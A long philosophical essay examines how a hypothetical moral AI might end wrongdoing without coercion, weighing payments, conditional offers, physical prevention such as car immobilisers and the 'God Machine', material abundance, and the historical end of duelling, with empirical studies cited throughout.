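A cut-off date is harder for a moral AI to make credible than for a government. If everyone knows that the AI will never use force when a gentler means would work, someone who takes up the practice after the date can reason that the AI will have to pay him too, because paying him is gentler than forcing him to stop. The AI could answer that paying him is not an adequate means, since it would produce more wrongdoers and so more victims. That is a good answer, but unless another gentle method would stop him, the AI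 must then let him continue or use force. Buyouts are therefore safest when backed by a ban on new entrants.

### Payment and conscience

Payment might also weaken the conscience that was already holding people back. In *A Fine Is a Price*, Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini (2000) studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. Six introduced a fine of 10 shekels, about $3, for parents who collected their children more than ten minutes late. Late collections roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents had apparently felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, and came to see lateness as a service they could buy.

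In the formula, money can lower *m*. Someone with a *g* of 2 and an *m* of 3 already refrains. If the AI offers her 1 to keep refraining, and the offer leads her to treat the choice as a business decision so that *m* falls to 0, she now gains 2 by doing wrong and only 1 by accepting. A payment of 5 would still be enough to keep her refraining, but if the payments ended, she would no longer have the scruple that used to restrain her.

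The day-care study covered only a few centres, and it tested a fine, not a reward. Later results are mixed. Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson (2008) offered people in Gothenburg about $7 to become blood donors. The offer reduced the share of women who agreed from 52% to 30% but had no significant effect among men. The drop among women disappeared when they could give the money to charity. Field evidence on actual donations is more favourable. Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim reported in *Science* in 2013 that 18 of the 19 incentives they reviewed had increased blood donation.

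In a larger and more recent test, Pol Campos-Mercade and colleagues (2021) found that offering Swedes about $24 raised COVID-19 vaccination by roughly four percentage points. Florian Schneider and colleagues (2023) looked for side effects and found no sign that the payments had made people less willing to take later doses or had damaged their sense of civic duty. So crowding out happens, but it isn't the usual result, and a payment well above *g* would mostly overcome it while the payments continued.

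Offers of money may do worse where people hold a practice sacred. Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues (2007) presented Israeli settlers and Palestinians with hypothetical peace deals that gave up something many of them regarded as sacred, such as land or the right of return. Adding money to the deal made the people who held these things sacred angrier and more supportive of violence. An AI that offered cash to end a religious rite or an ancestral way of life could expect the same reaction. A respectful concession from the other side might work better, since it softened opposition in the same experiments.

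### When an offer works like a threat

The payments discussed so far have been things that nobody was owed. In Nozick's slave example, by contrast, the owner proposes to skip a beating if the slave obeys. This proposal counts as a threat because the slave already had a right not to be beaten.

Suppose a moral AI discovers a cure for a fatal disease and will share it only with people who give up some wrongful practice. For one patient, dying is worth 0 and being cured is worth 10, but she loses 3 by giving up the practice. She therefore ends up with 7 if she accepts and 0 if she refuses.

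Whether the AI has threatened her depends on whether she is entitled to the cure. If she is not, her baseline is 0 and refusing leaves her there, so the AI has made her a good offer. If she is, her baseline is 10 and refusing leaves her 10 below it, so the AI has threatened her.

How badly she wants the cure does not determine whether the proposal is coercive. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* describes a buyer whose life will be incomplete without a first edition of *On Liberty*. The owner can set a high price without coercing him, because the buyer had no claim on the book. Joel Feinberg disagreed about extreme cases. As Kiener explains, Feinberg thought a millionaire makes a coercive offer when he will pay for a child's life-saving treatment only if the mother sleeps with him, since she has no acceptable alternative. On Feinberg's view, the AI's proposal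 would probably be coercive even if the AI owed nobody the cure.

There is a strong case that the AI owes people the doses. If further doses cost almost nothing, withholding one is like refusing to pull a drowning man out of a pond unless he first changes his ways. Most moral views include a duty to save a life when doing so takes little money or effort, and an AI that always acts rightly would fulfil that duty without conditions. Wrongdoers do not obviously lose their claim to be saved, since doctors treat wounded murderers. If the AI bargained with a whole country and the country refused, the people who died would include children and others who had never taken part in the practice.

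The case for attaching a condition is stronger if doses are scarce, because the AI then has to choose among patients on some basis. It is also stronger if the practice causes the disease. For example, if a virus kept emerging from crowded poultry sheds, asking people to close the sheds would be part of treating the disease.

The AI's past conduct can matter too. Zimmerman held that an offer can coerce when the person making it has actively kept the recipient from something better, as when an employer offers a badly paid job while blocking other work. An AI that bought up the medical laboratories and then set conditions on its own cure would be in much the same position.

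Past generosity creates a different problem. If the AI had given away every medicine for twenty years and then attached a condition to the next one, anyone who refused would lose something she had every reason to expect, taking the normal course of events as the baseline. Frankfurt objected to this baseline because a merchant who raises his prices also leaves customers worse off than before, yet he has only made them a worse offer. That seems right for a merchant, whose customers can go elsewhere, but after twenty years of free medicine, patients might have no other supplier left.

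In *Strings Attached* (2012), the political theorist Ruth Grant argues that the distinction between offers and threats leaves out too much. She thinks incentives are a form of power, alongside force and persuasion, because they are a way of getting others to do what one wants. They are also trades, which people usually consider fair if both sides agree, but a bribe is a voluntary exchange that benefits both parties and is still wrong. Grant asks whether an incentive serves a legitimate purpose, whether people can respond to it freely, and how it affects the character of those involved. One of her cases is the International Monetary Fund, which lends to governments in crisis on condition that they change their economic policies. A government may sign freely even when it has nowhere else to borrow.

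A moral AI would pass Grant's test of purpose, because the practices it paid people to give up really would be wrong, but it would have more trouble with her other questions. The AI could outbid everyone, so it would gradually set the terms on which people farmed, worked and raised children, even if each person had agreed willingly. People who were paid for every improvement might also stop asking whether the practice had been wrong and ask only how much the AI would pay for the next improvement.

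The AI could avoid threatening anyone by giving people whatever it owes them and bargaining only with what is left. But a duty to help grows as helping gets easier, and a very capable AI would find almost any help easy to give. It would owe people medicine, food and safety without conditions, so it could bargain only with luxuries, which a slaveholder might well refuse.

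## Making wrongdoing physically impossible

An offer fails if the wrongdoer would rather keep the practice. Design avoids this problem by making the act impossible, so it doesn't need his agreement, and nobody threatens or pays him.

Cars provide two examples. With an electronic immobiliser, the engine will not start unless the car's computer recognises the key, so a thief who copies only the metal part can't drive away, as Carbuyer's *What is a car immobiliser and does my car have one?* explains. With an alcohol interlock, the engine will not start, even for the car's owner, until the driver has blown into a tube and the device has found little enough alcohol on her breath.

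### The fall in car theft

Thefts of vehicles in England and Wales fell by 87% between 1993 and 2016. In *The effectiveness of vehicle security devices*, Farrell, Tseloni and Tilley (2011) found that thieves were up to 25 times less likely to steal a car with central locking, an immobiliser and often an alarm than a car with no security.

That figure overstates the effect on car theft overall. A thief who can't start a new car may take an older one parked nearby, and people who buy well-protected cars may also park them in safer places. In an early version of *The engine immobilizer*, the economists van Ours and Vollaard (2013) dealt with both problems by using a European Union rule that made immobilisers compulsory in new cars from 1998. Under the rule, whether a car had one depended largely on when it was built, and much less on how careful its owner was. Using Dutch data for 1995 to 2008,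 they estimated that fitting every car with an immobiliser halved the risk of theft, even after allowing for thefts that shifted to unprotected cars. They lowered the estimate to 40% in the published version. Preventing one theft cost 1,700 euros, for 34 devices at 50 euros each.

Displacement to other cars was worst at the beginning. Nick Morgan and colleagues compared countries where immobilisers became standard at different rates, according to Russell Webster, who writes about drugs and crime. The devices had little effect at first because thieves switched to older cars, but theft dropped sharply once most cars had one. Judging the policy by its first few years might therefore have led someone to abandon it too early.

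Thieves could also have moved to other crimes. Some broke into houses to steal car keys, and others later learned to relay the signal from a keyless fob. But Farrell, Tilley and colleagues (2011), in *The crime drop and the security hypothesis*, suggest that the fall in car theft may have reduced other crime, including violence. Farrell, Tilley and Tseloni call car theft a "keystone" crime, because criminals use stolen cars for transport, and a "debut" crime, because it is often a young offender's first. Both hypotheses are plausible, but many kinds of crime were falling at the time, and it is hard to tell how much of that the fall in car theft caused.

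That wider fall also makes it harder to judge how much immobilisers contributed. The economist Steven Levitt (2004) attributed the American decline in crime to more police, more imprisonment, the waning of crack cocaine and the legalisation of abortion. Morgan, in a 2014 study for the British Home Office, attributed up to a third of the fall in theft and similar crimes in England and Wales to the end of a heroin epidemic. If the Dutch estimate of 40% also held there, immobilisers would have reduced every 100 vehicle thefts to 60, and other causes, including better locks and alarms, would have to explain the further fall to 13.

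There is good evidence that immobilisers greatly reduced car theft, but much weaker evidence that they drove the general fall in crime. A more recent American case supports the first claim. Kia and Hyundai sold many cars in the United States without immobilisers, and thefts of those models soared after videos showing how to start them spread in 2021 and 2022. Many people were evidently still willing to steal a car if it was easy enough.

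### Whether a lock is coercion

The legal scholar Roger Brownsword calls such control "technological management". In *Law, Technology and Society* (2019), he contrasts it with rules, which tell people what they ought to do or give them a self-interested reason to do it, while technological management determines what they *can* do. Suppose members of a golf club keep driving their carts across the greens. The club could appeal to their consideration, fine them, or buy carts that stop at the edge of the green. If the carts stop automatically, considerate and selfish members behave identically, and nobody can show respect for the greens by keeping off them. Brownsword worries about what this does to a community that wants its members to do the right thing for the right reason.

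Rich (2013), in *Should We Make Crime Impossible?*, discusses a narrower group of devices, which he calls "impossibility structures". A government requires them, they apply to everyone, and they prevent an act instead of only forbidding it. An alcohol interlock that the law requires in every new car qualifies. A lock that a homeowner buys does not, because no government requires it. A red-light camera doesn't qualify because it makes punishment more certain but leaves the driver able to go through the light. A court-ordered interlock for a convicted drunk driver is also excluded, because it applies only to someone a court has found guilty. Rich points out that the conviction is what normally justifies restricting a person, so a universal interlock needs some other justification.

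These devices threaten no one, but people can lose freedom without being threatened. The philosopher Hillel Steiner argued in the 1970s that threats do not reduce freedom at all, because a threatened person can still do the act and accept the consequences. On his view, only prevention takes freedom away, so a perfect lock restricts people more than a heavy fine. Most people would say that threats restrict freedom too, but Steiner is right that locks do. A moral AI therefore could not show that its methods were gentle just by showing that it had threatened nobody.

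Under J. R. Lucas's definition, even a car lock is force against the thief, which seems too broad, because every house wall would then be force against everyone outside it. A better test is whether the device controls the person's own body or mind, or takes away the use of something he already controls. By this test the lock is not force, because the thief does not control the car before he steals it and so loses only an opportunity. A clamp on his own car would be force, because it would take away his use of it.

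This test is based on what people control now rather than what they are entitled to control, because using entitlement would again make the optimistic argument true by definition.

### From car locks to the God Machine

A lock on one's own car passes the test easily. The European immobiliser rule coerced manufacturers, though not thieves, by banning the sale of new cars without the device. A moral AI could avoid this coercion too by giving manufacturers a free immobiliser that their customers wanted.

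An interlock in every car fails the test, because it can stop people from driving cars they own. The case for one is still strong. Rich reports that crashes involving drunk drivers killed more than 10,000 Americans in 2009, almost a third of all road deaths. When he wrote, the federal government and carmakers were developing a sensor that would measure alcohol in the air around the driver or through her skin, so that sober drivers would barely notice it. In 2021 Congress told the road safety regulator to require technology against impaired driving in new cars, but the regulator missed its 2024 deadline. In the 1970s the government briefly required interlocks that kept a car from starting until the driver fastened her seat belt, but the public objected so strongly that Congress forbade the requirement.

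A universal device also affects many people who were never going to do wrong. Suppose drivers start their cars a million times in a day, and are drunk 1,000 of those times. If the sensor wrongly stops one in 1,000 sober drivers, it strands 999 people, about as many as the drunk drivers it could catch. Rich also describes a husband who is over the limit but is the only person available to drive his pregnant wife to hospital. An emergency override would help him, but drunk people with poor judgement would use it too. Other drivers might get round the sensor by taking a different drug. Requiring everyone by law to have an interlock may still be justified, but it is mildly coercive, unlike letting drivers choose one for their own cars.

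In *Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine* (2012), Savulescu and Persson imagine a far more powerful device, the God Machine. They describe it in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016) as a computer that monitors every person's mental states and can change them within nanoseconds. If someone is about to decide to commit murder, torture or rape, it makes him change his mind or forget the idea without his noticing. It doesn't prevent petty theft or tax evasion, because its inventors believe that interfering with freedom is bad and justified only to prevent a greater harm.

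They compare the machine to the law, which already restricts people without enslaving them. They admit that the machine is more restrictive, since a person can break a law but cannot perform an act that the machine prevents. In a passage quoted in *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, they argue that the benefit of having no victims of serious crime would outweigh any loss of freedom.

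The comparison with law leaves out how the machine works. A lock stops a thief without changing what he thinks, but the God Machine changes what people think without giving them a reason. Like manipulation, this bypasses their reasoning. Rich made a related point in a newspaper article summarised in Elon University's *Michael Rich publishes op-ed in The New York Times*. He thought perfect prevention could be permissible for strict-liability crimes, which require no guilty intention, but that for most other offences it would threaten people's freedom to think, even about committing crimes. A sensor can measure alcohol without detecting the driver's intentions, but a machine that prevents murder by detecting decisions to kill has to monitor everyone's thoughts.

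In *Better Living Through Chemistry?*, Sparrow argues that the God Machine would take away people's freedom even if it never intervened. He borrows Philip Pettit's example of a slave whose benevolent master lets him do as he likes. The slave is still unfree, because the master could interfere whenever he chose. People under the God Machine would be in the same position, since the techniques that prevent murder could be used to control any other decision.

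Persson and Savulescu suggest that an elected assembly could regularly review which acts the machine prevents. That would help, because people have less to fear from a power they can control. But Persson and Savulescu also want some acts to stay forbidden forever and others to stay permitted forever. If members of the assembly were about to decide otherwise, the machine would change their minds. Voters could never know whether their representatives had agreed freely.

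### What the ability to do wrong is worth

The bioethicist John Harris has defended the "freedom to fall", meaning the freedom to choose wrongly. In *Moral Blindness* (2016), he questions whether anything can count as moral enhancement if it denies people the chance to choose to be good. One worry is that if nobody could commit murder, nobody would seem to deserve praise for refraining.

Persson and Savulescu answer with a thought experiment based on Harry Frankfurt's work. Someone considers the reasons and decides to do the right thing. Unknown to her, a mechanism in her brain would have changed her decision if she had been about to choose wrongly, but it never had to act. She decided for the same reasons anyone else would, so she deserves the same praise.

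That seems right, but *Objections to the God Machine Thought Experiment* questions whether people could properly give such praise to themselves or anyone else. The machine leaves no trace when it acts, so a man who had never killed anyone could not tell whether he was decent or the machine had stopped him. Locks do less damage to moral credit, because a thief knows when a car won't start. But they may leave his motives unchanged, as *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* observes of any method that restricts only action.

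Being able to break a rule can also help people discover that it is wrong. Rich gives the example of Mildred and Richard Loving, whose conviction under Virginia's ban on interracial marriage led the Supreme Court to strike the ban down in 1967. If Virginia had been able to make such marriages impossible, the Lovings would have had no conviction to challenge. Rich adds that people may not know that a government has removed an option, and so may never complain about it.

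A moral AI is assumed to know what is right, so it would not have enforced Virginia's law. This weakens the argument from error but does not refute it. A device may enforce a simpler rule than the one morality requires, as an interlock does when it stops the husband driving to hospital. Other people may also take control of the device. Sparrow warns that any technology that can reliably change people's motives could help authoritarian governments make their citizens docile. People who could not check the AI's moral knowledge would also have no way to tell a justified restriction from a mistaken one.

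The benefit is that potential victims keep their lives and safety. Persson and Savulescu quote Ivan Karamazov, the Dostoevsky character who asks why people should have to know good and evil if that knowledge requires a child to be tortured. They think people could learn from lesser wrongs instead, and that whatever a torturer learns by torturing does not justify the victim's suffering. This seems right. The God Machine would be easy to defend if it took away only the ability to commit murder, which has very little value. But people would also have to live under something that reads and edits everyone's thoughts, which is a much greater loss.

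That drawback comes from the method, so a moral AI might be able to avoid it by protecting victims in another way. For example, it could give people light clothing that no knife or bullet could penetrate. A mugger would lose only the opportunity to stab or shoot them, and nobody would have to read his mind. This kind of protection is non-coercive, as are car locks and interlocks that drivers choose for themselves. A compulsory interlock is coercive, although it may be justified. The God Machine is also coercive, because it controls people's minds.

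The non-coercive versions are seriously limited, however, because they work best against people trying to reach something they do not yet control, and many grave wrongs happen to victims already in someone's power. An AI could give every enslaved person clothing that protected them from whips and open every locked door. This would be just, but it would take away control that the slaveholder already had, so it would still be coercion by the test used for the interlock. Disabling the equipment in a slaughterhouse would also be coercion by that test, whether or not killing animals for meat is wrong. In such cases, the AI would have to change what the person in control wants or use some force.

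## Whether abundance removes the motives for wrongdoing

One way to change what people want is to give them so much that they have nothing to gain by doing wrong. People don't rob their neighbours for air, because everyone already has enough of it. If a moral AI could make food, housing, medicine and luxuries just as plentiful, perhaps it could leave wrongdoers alone and wait for their motives to disappear.

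### The argument from plenty

In *Of Justice*, part of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume imagined that nature gave everyone whatever "his most voracious appetites can want". He thought people in that world would never have invented property. Someone who lost a coat could pick up another just as good, so a rule against taking coats would be an "idle ceremonial". People already leave air unowned, and where land is plentiful and water scarce, they may own the water but not the land.

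In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls counted moderate scarcity among the "circumstances of justice", the conditions under which questions of justice arise. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* explains moderate scarcity as there being too little for everyone to have as much as they want. When there is more than enough, nobody needs to ask about fair shares, as with fresh air and clean water before the industrial revolution.

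An optimist could turn this into an argument about wrongdoing in general:

1. Want drives most serious wrongdoing.
2. Abundance ends want.
3. So abundance would end most serious wrongdoing.

Hume himself made a much narrower claim, about possessions only. In *Of the origin of justice and property*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he divided goods into peace of mind, the advantages of the body, and possessions. He thought that nobody can take away another person's peace of mind, and that an attacker who destroys someone's health gains nothing by it. Only possessions are both scarce and easy to transfer undamaged, so they need rules. This leaves out the attacker who wants to hurt someone. Hume mentioned envy and revenge, but set them aside because people feel them only at intervals and towards particular people. That is a reasonable way to explain the origin of property,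 but it doesn't address the harm to the people who are targets of envy and revenge.

Hume also noticed that the poets' golden age needed the absence of avarice, ambition and cruelty as well as rivers of wine and milk. He considered this absence a greater advantage than the good weather.

Estlund (2016), in *What Is Circumstantial about Justice?*, points out that Hume's account concerns property, while Rawls and many others drop that restriction. Estlund argues that questions of justice can arise wherever people's interests or convictions conflict, even if those people are all morally flawless and need no rules to behave well. For example, two parents with unlimited money can still disagree about which religion to teach their child. Abundance could therefore make property law pointless and still leave people many ways to treat each other unjustly.

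The optimist's argument also depends on an ambiguity in the word "want", which can mean lacking something or desiring it. Abundance ends lack almost by definition, but lack may not drive most serious wrongdoing. Nearly all wrongdoing is driven by desire, and more goods can satisfy only some desires.

Hume called the desire for possessions "insatiable", and the behaviour of very rich people gives him some support. Annette Alstadsæter, Niels Johannesen and Gabriel Zucman (2019) matched leaked records from offshore banks to Scandinavian tax data and estimated that the richest 0.01% of households evaded about a quarter of the tax they owed. Being rich was not enough to make these people honest, although complete abundance might leave no taxes to evade.

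### Sorting wrongs by motive

We can tell whether abundance would remove a motive by asking whether the wrongdoer would be content to get what he wants without harming anyone. A mugger would usually be happy to find the same cash in the street. A man seeking revenge would not be content with a gift instead, because he wants his enemy to suffer.

Police records of killings give some idea of how common different motives are. According to the FBI, arguments, including lovers' quarrels, led to 41.8% of the American murders in 2010 whose circumstances were known. Another 23.1% happened during other felonies, including drug crimes, rape and robbery. Robbery alone accounted for less than a tenth. The sociologist Marvin Wolfgang found a similar pattern in Philadelphia, where more than a third of killings between 1948 and 1952 began with something trivial, such as an insult or a jostle.

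Money may have played a part in the rest of the murders too. People argue about debts, and an insult may matter more to a man who has little besides his reputation. The FBI also had no information on the circumstances of more than a third of the murders. Still, most killings would be hard to explain as attempts to get scarce goods.

Many other killings are motivated by sexual control. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that 87,000 women and girls were murdered in 2017, about 50,000 of them by partners or relatives. Abundance would not remove the motive of a man who kills his wife because she is leaving him, since an AI could not manufacture what he wants.

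In *Virtuous Violence* (2014), the anthropologist Alan Fiske and the psychologist Tage Rai argue that most people who commit violence feel that it is morally right, or even a duty. On their account, people use violence to make their relationships what they think those relationships should be. A father beats a disobedient son to uphold his authority, and a gang attacks a rival to avenge one of its members. If Fiske and Rai are right, abundance would not prevent most violence, because someone who believes that a blasphemer deserves to die does not stop believing it when he gets richer.

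It is hard to establish that most violence is morally motivated, however, because nobody has a representative sample of violent acts with reliable information about the motives. Fiske and Rai rely heavily on what violent people and their societies say about violence, and people who have hurt someone have a reason to claim they were justified. The psychologist Albert Bandura offered a rival explanation, "moral disengagement", in which people who want to do harm for other reasons talk themselves out of feeling guilty. Fiske and Rai also use "moral" so broadly that it can cover a husband who hits his wife for contradicting him and thinks she deserved it, even though he also gets his way.

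An experiment supports part of their view. Rai, Piercarlo Valdesolo and Jesse Graham (2017) found that dehumanising victims made people more willing to harm them for personal gain, but not for moral reasons. The two kinds of motive therefore seem to work differently, although the result doesn't show which is more common. The argument from plenty faces a serious problem even if sincere moral conviction motivates only a large minority of violence.

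The argument that abundance removes the motives for wrongdoing is especially weak for ideological violence. The economists Alan Krueger and Jitka Malečková (2003) compared 129 dead fighters from Hezbollah, the Lebanese militant group, with other Lebanese people of similar age. About 28% of the fighters came from poor families, against 33% of the comparison group, and the fighters were more likely to have attended secondary school. Poverty may still help to cause the conflicts that such groups join, but it does not explain who joins the groups.

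### When the harm itself is wanted

Abundance is least likely to remove the motive for wrongdoing when someone wants the harm itself and would pay for it. Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter (2002) had 240 students play a game in which each could contribute money to a shared project or keep it and still benefit from the others' contributions. Players could then give up some of their own money to make another player lose a larger amount. They never met the same partners again, so they could not profit from changing anyone's behavior, but 84% of them punished someone at least once.

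That punishment was mild and arguably fair, and it made people contribute more. But it also shows that people will give up material goods to make someone else lose some. Making people richer doesn't remove the desire to punish, and it makes punishment easier to afford.

Some people want to hurt victims who have done nothing to them. Erin Buckels, Daniel Jones and Delroy Paulhus (2013) let participants blast an innocent opponent with noise. When participants had to do a boring task first, only those who scored high on a test of sadism were willing to do the extra work. Loud noise is much milder than torture, but the result suggests that some people value cruelty for its own sake.

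The psychologist Roy Baumeister, in *Evil* (1997), thought that only a small minority of people who do serious harm enjoy it. If so, cruelty accounts for few wrongs, though some of them are among the worst. An AI might offer people who enjoy doing harm realistic simulations in which nobody suffers. These would be a substitute for real victims rather than a form of abundance, and they would fail with anyone who cared whether the victim was real.

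### What happens when people receive money

Motives are difficult to observe, but researchers can see whether people commit fewer crimes after getting money. In *Does Wealth Inhibit Criminal Behavior?*, Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2023) matched the players of four Swedish lotteries to the national register of convictions. They compared players who had the same chance of winning each prize, such as people of the same age and sex who held equal numbers of tickets in a draw, so luck alone decided which of them became richer.

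The table shows the effect of winning 1 million kronor, about $150,000, on the chance of a conviction in the next seven years. The intervals for particular crimes are approximate, calculated from the standard errors.

| Crime | Average chance of conviction (%) | Effect (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 2.73 | +0.28 | −0.16 to +0.72 |
| For economic gain | 0.61 | +0.04 | −0.19 to +0.27 |
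| Violent | 0.27 | +0.03 | −0.19 to +0.25 |
| Drugs | 0.06 | −0.07 | −0.15 to +0.02 |
| Traffic | 1.65 | −0.02 | −0.34 to +0.31 |

None of the effects of lottery wins on crime is statistically significant. Cesarini and colleagues converted the prizes into a yearly income and could rule out an effect even a fifth as large as the ordinary relationship between income and crime. Swedish men in the poorest tenth of the population are five times as likely to be convicted over five years as men in the richest tenth. That difference must come mostly from other things, such as upbringing or the damage that a criminal record does to someone's earnings.

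The result is less decisive for theft than for crime in general. About three-fifths of the players with a conviction had one for a traffic offence, and few people speed because they are poor. For economic crimes, the interval includes a fall of 0.19 percentage points, almost a third of the average. The players were also fairly typical Swedes, so the study provides little evidence about people in desperate need.

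Alaska gives smaller sums to far more people. Since 1982 the state has paid almost every resident a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. *Universal Cash and Crime* (Watson, Reimer and Guettabi, 2019) compares police incidents before and after the payments. Substance-abuse incidents rose by 14% the day after payment and were 10% higher over the following four weeks. Property crime fell by 8%, and violent crime did not change. According to ISER's *PFD study shows little impact on crime* (2019), a summary from the researchers' own institute, the data came from Anchorage between 2000 and 2016, and over a whole year the payments raised substance-abuse crime by 1.05% and reduced property crime by 0.61%.

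A dividend might also have slower effects that do not show up around payday. Dorsett (2020), in *A Bayesian structural time series analysis of the effect of basic income*, used crime in other states to estimate what would have happened in Alaska without the dividend. His central estimate was that the dividend reduced property crime by 3.6%, but the 95% interval runs from a fall of 38% to a rise of 73%. He found a large fall in murder, but warned that his model had predicted Alaskan murder rates poorly even before the dividend began. Larger dividends went with less property crime in his data, whereas Watson and colleagues found that the size of the payment had no effect on property crime. Alaska therefore provides little evidence either way about long-term effects.

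The evidence that money prevents crime is clearer for people who badly need it. Manasi Deshpande and Michael Mueller-Smith (2022) studied young Americans who had received disability benefits as children. A 1996 law made officials review their eligibility at 18, so people born weeks apart faced very different risks of losing the money. Those who lost it had 20% more criminal charges over the next two decades, and 60% more for crimes that bring in income, such as theft and fraud.

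Other studies of poor people had similar results. Cesarini and colleagues cite research in which income support for former prisoners reduced crime, especially crime committed for money. They also discuss a study by Randall Akee and colleagues (2010) of American families who received a share of a casino's profits. An extra $4,000 a year reduced the chance that a child had committed a minor crime by age 21 by 17.9 percentage points, though the 95% interval runs from almost no effect to a reduction of about 35 points. In Sweden, the estimated effect of a parent's lottery win on children's convictions was close to zero. The most likely explanation for these differences is that money prevents crime when it relieves hardship but has little effect on crime once people are comfortable.

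### Why a windfall is not plenty

None of these studies tested anything like lasting abundance. The Alaskan dividend averaged about 6% of household income, so recipients still had rent to pay. A prize of 1 million kronor is worth about $9,000 a year if spread over 20 years. Winners also keep their friends and habits, and seven years may be too short to change them. People who grew up without scarcity might behave differently.

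A windfall also leaves everyone else's situation unchanged. A thief steals a phone partly because he can sell it. If phones were free, nobody would buy it, and he would have no reason to take it except to spite the owner. A lottery can't test this because the winner's neighbours still have to buy their phones, so the windfall studies probably understate the effect of abundance in this respect.

Studies of lottery winners may overstate the effect of abundance on motives related to rank. A lottery winner becomes richer than his neighbours, but if everyone became rich together, nobody would rise in rank.

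Changes over centuries are a better guide to the effects of growing prosperity. The criminologist Manuel Eisner (2003) estimated that England's homicide rate fell from about 23 per 100,000 people a year in the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries to about 1 in the twentieth. Most of the fall came before 1800, when ordinary people were still poor by modern standards. Stronger courts and changing manners probably contributed more to it than prosperity did.

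### Rank and power over others

The economist Fred Hirsch, in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), described goods that growth cannot make plentiful. These are now usually called positional goods, and their value lies in having more of them than others do, as with rank. Only ten people in a hundred can be in the richest tenth, however rich the group becomes. If everyone gets a degree, having one no longer helps anyone stand out to an employer.

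Many people care about their position relative to others. Sara Solnick and David Hemenway (1998) asked people at Harvard's public health school to choose between earning $50,000 while others earned $25,000 and earning $100,000 while others earned $200,000, with the same prices in both cases. About half chose the lower income. The choice was hypothetical, but the result suggests that making everyone rich would disappoint some people.

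Competition for rank is often harmless, but it can lead rich people to commit crimes. In 2019 American prosecutors charged dozens of wealthy parents over a scheme to get their children into selective universities with bribes and faked test scores. More money would not have removed the parents' motive, since those universities are valuable partly because they turn most people away.

A moral AI could create more things to be good at, so that someone undistinguished at work could be the best local gardener or chess player. This would help people who want to be admired for something, but it would not satisfy a man who wants to outrank a particular rival, or a family that expects its neighbours to defer to it. People whose high rank depends on others having less might oppose abundance, much as livestock farmers oppose cultivated meat.

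Power over another person is even harder to supply. Not everyone can have it at once, because one person's mastery requires someone else to submit. Abundance would remove the economic motive for slavery, but it would not satisfy an owner who wanted mastery for its own sake.

Hume described relations like this in a passage about creatures too weak to resist people. He thought people would be bound by humanity to treat such creatures gently, but not bound by justice. He applied this to animals, and observed that Europeans had been tempted to think of Native Americans in the same way. Whether or not he was right to separate justice from humanity, on his account the victim's safety depends on the kindness of the powerful, which abundance doesn't produce.

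Abundance can help victims even when it leaves the abuser's wishes unchanged. A woman with her own home and income can more easily leave a violent husband. Ana Maria Buller and colleagues (2018) reviewed research on cash payments in poorer countries and reported that eleven of fourteen quantitative studies found less violence between partners. The money may have given women more bargaining power or reduced stress in the household. Payments do not always protect victims, however. Cesarini and colleagues cite a study that found more domestic violence around the time welfare payments arrived. Victims also need to be free to use the money, and enslaved or imprisoned people are not.

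### Wrongs that grow with wealth

Some practices expand because people can afford more of them. According to United Nations food statistics, the world produced about 23 kilograms of meat per person in 1961 and now produces more than 40. In China, the supply per person rose from about 4 kilograms to more than 60 as the country became richer. Religion and custom also affect consumption, keeping it low in much of India, and consumption tends to level off in the richest countries. But if critics are right that raising and killing animals for meat is seriously wrong, prosperity has greatly increased this wrongdoing.

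People eat meat because they want a convenient and enjoyable meal. They rarely want the animal to suffer, and the harm is a side effect, like the pollution from a traveller's flight. A substitute such as cultivated meat could therefore let people grow richer without causing more harm. The AI would have to make sure a good substitute was available before it made people rich, or they would first buy more of the harmful product. More wealth would also give ideological groups better weapons and more time to fight.

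Abundance would therefore do most to prevent crimes of need, and much less to prevent wrongs people commit to gain rank or obedience or to make others suffer. The table shows the likely effect on each motive if a moral AI supplied abundance and did nothing else.

| Motive | Example | Likely effect of abundance |
|---|---|---|
| Need | Stealing food | Removes it |
| Gain beyond need | Fraud by a rich investor | Weakens it, and removes it where the goods lose all resale value |
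| Status | Bribing a university official | Mostly leaves it alone |
| Sexual control | Beating a partner who tries to leave | Leaves it alone, but makes escape easier |
| Mastery | Keeping a slave in order to be obeyed | Leaves it alone |
| Revenge | Killing a personal enemy | Leaves it alone, though it may prevent quarrels over money |
| Ideology | Bombing a rival sect | Leaves it alone or strengthens it by supplying weapons |
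| Cruelty | Torture for pleasure | Leaves it alone |
| Convenience | Eating meat, if that is wrong | Strengthens it until a good substitute exists |

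## Honour codes and the end of duelling

Making everyone rich does little to prevent wrongs that people commit to protect their standing, such as duelling. From the late sixteenth century to the mid-nineteenth, a British gentleman who felt insulted could challenge the other man to a fight, at first with swords and later with pistols. Neither man stood to gain money, and some who fought thought duelling was wrong.

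Colonel Thomas wrote a note the evening before the duel that killed him. An MP named Turner read from it in the House of Commons in 1844, according to Hansard, the published record of Parliament's debates. Thomas wrote that he seriously opposed duelling and that it proved neither courage nor good breeding. He thought almost anyone could find the physical courage to fight, but few had the moral courage to "stem the tide of public scorn".

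Duelling also had defenders, who could point out that both men had agreed to fight, though a man did not agree very freely if everyone he knew would despise him for refusing. Some people also thought that the fear of a challenge kept gentlemen polite.

### Why gentlemen fought

An honour code is a set of rules for keeping the respect of a particular group. In *The Honor Code* (2010), the best-known account of how duelling ended, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah calls such a group an "honour world". A gentleman's honour world consisted of other gentlemen, who expected him to challenge anyone who seriously insulted him and to accept a challenge from an equal. If he refused, they took him for a coward.

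In 1785 a Captain Bulkley asked for an official inquiry into another captain's offensive behaviour. His fellow officers refused to associate with him until he had fought the man, according to *Killing with Courtesy* (2008). Civilians felt the same pressure. *The taming of the duel* (Shoemaker, 2002) describes a quarrel between the politicians William Adam and Charles James Fox. Adam accepted Fox's assurance that he had not meant a speech as an insult, but later said that his friends were not satisfied. He asked Fox to publish a letter clearing him, and when Fox refused, they fought.

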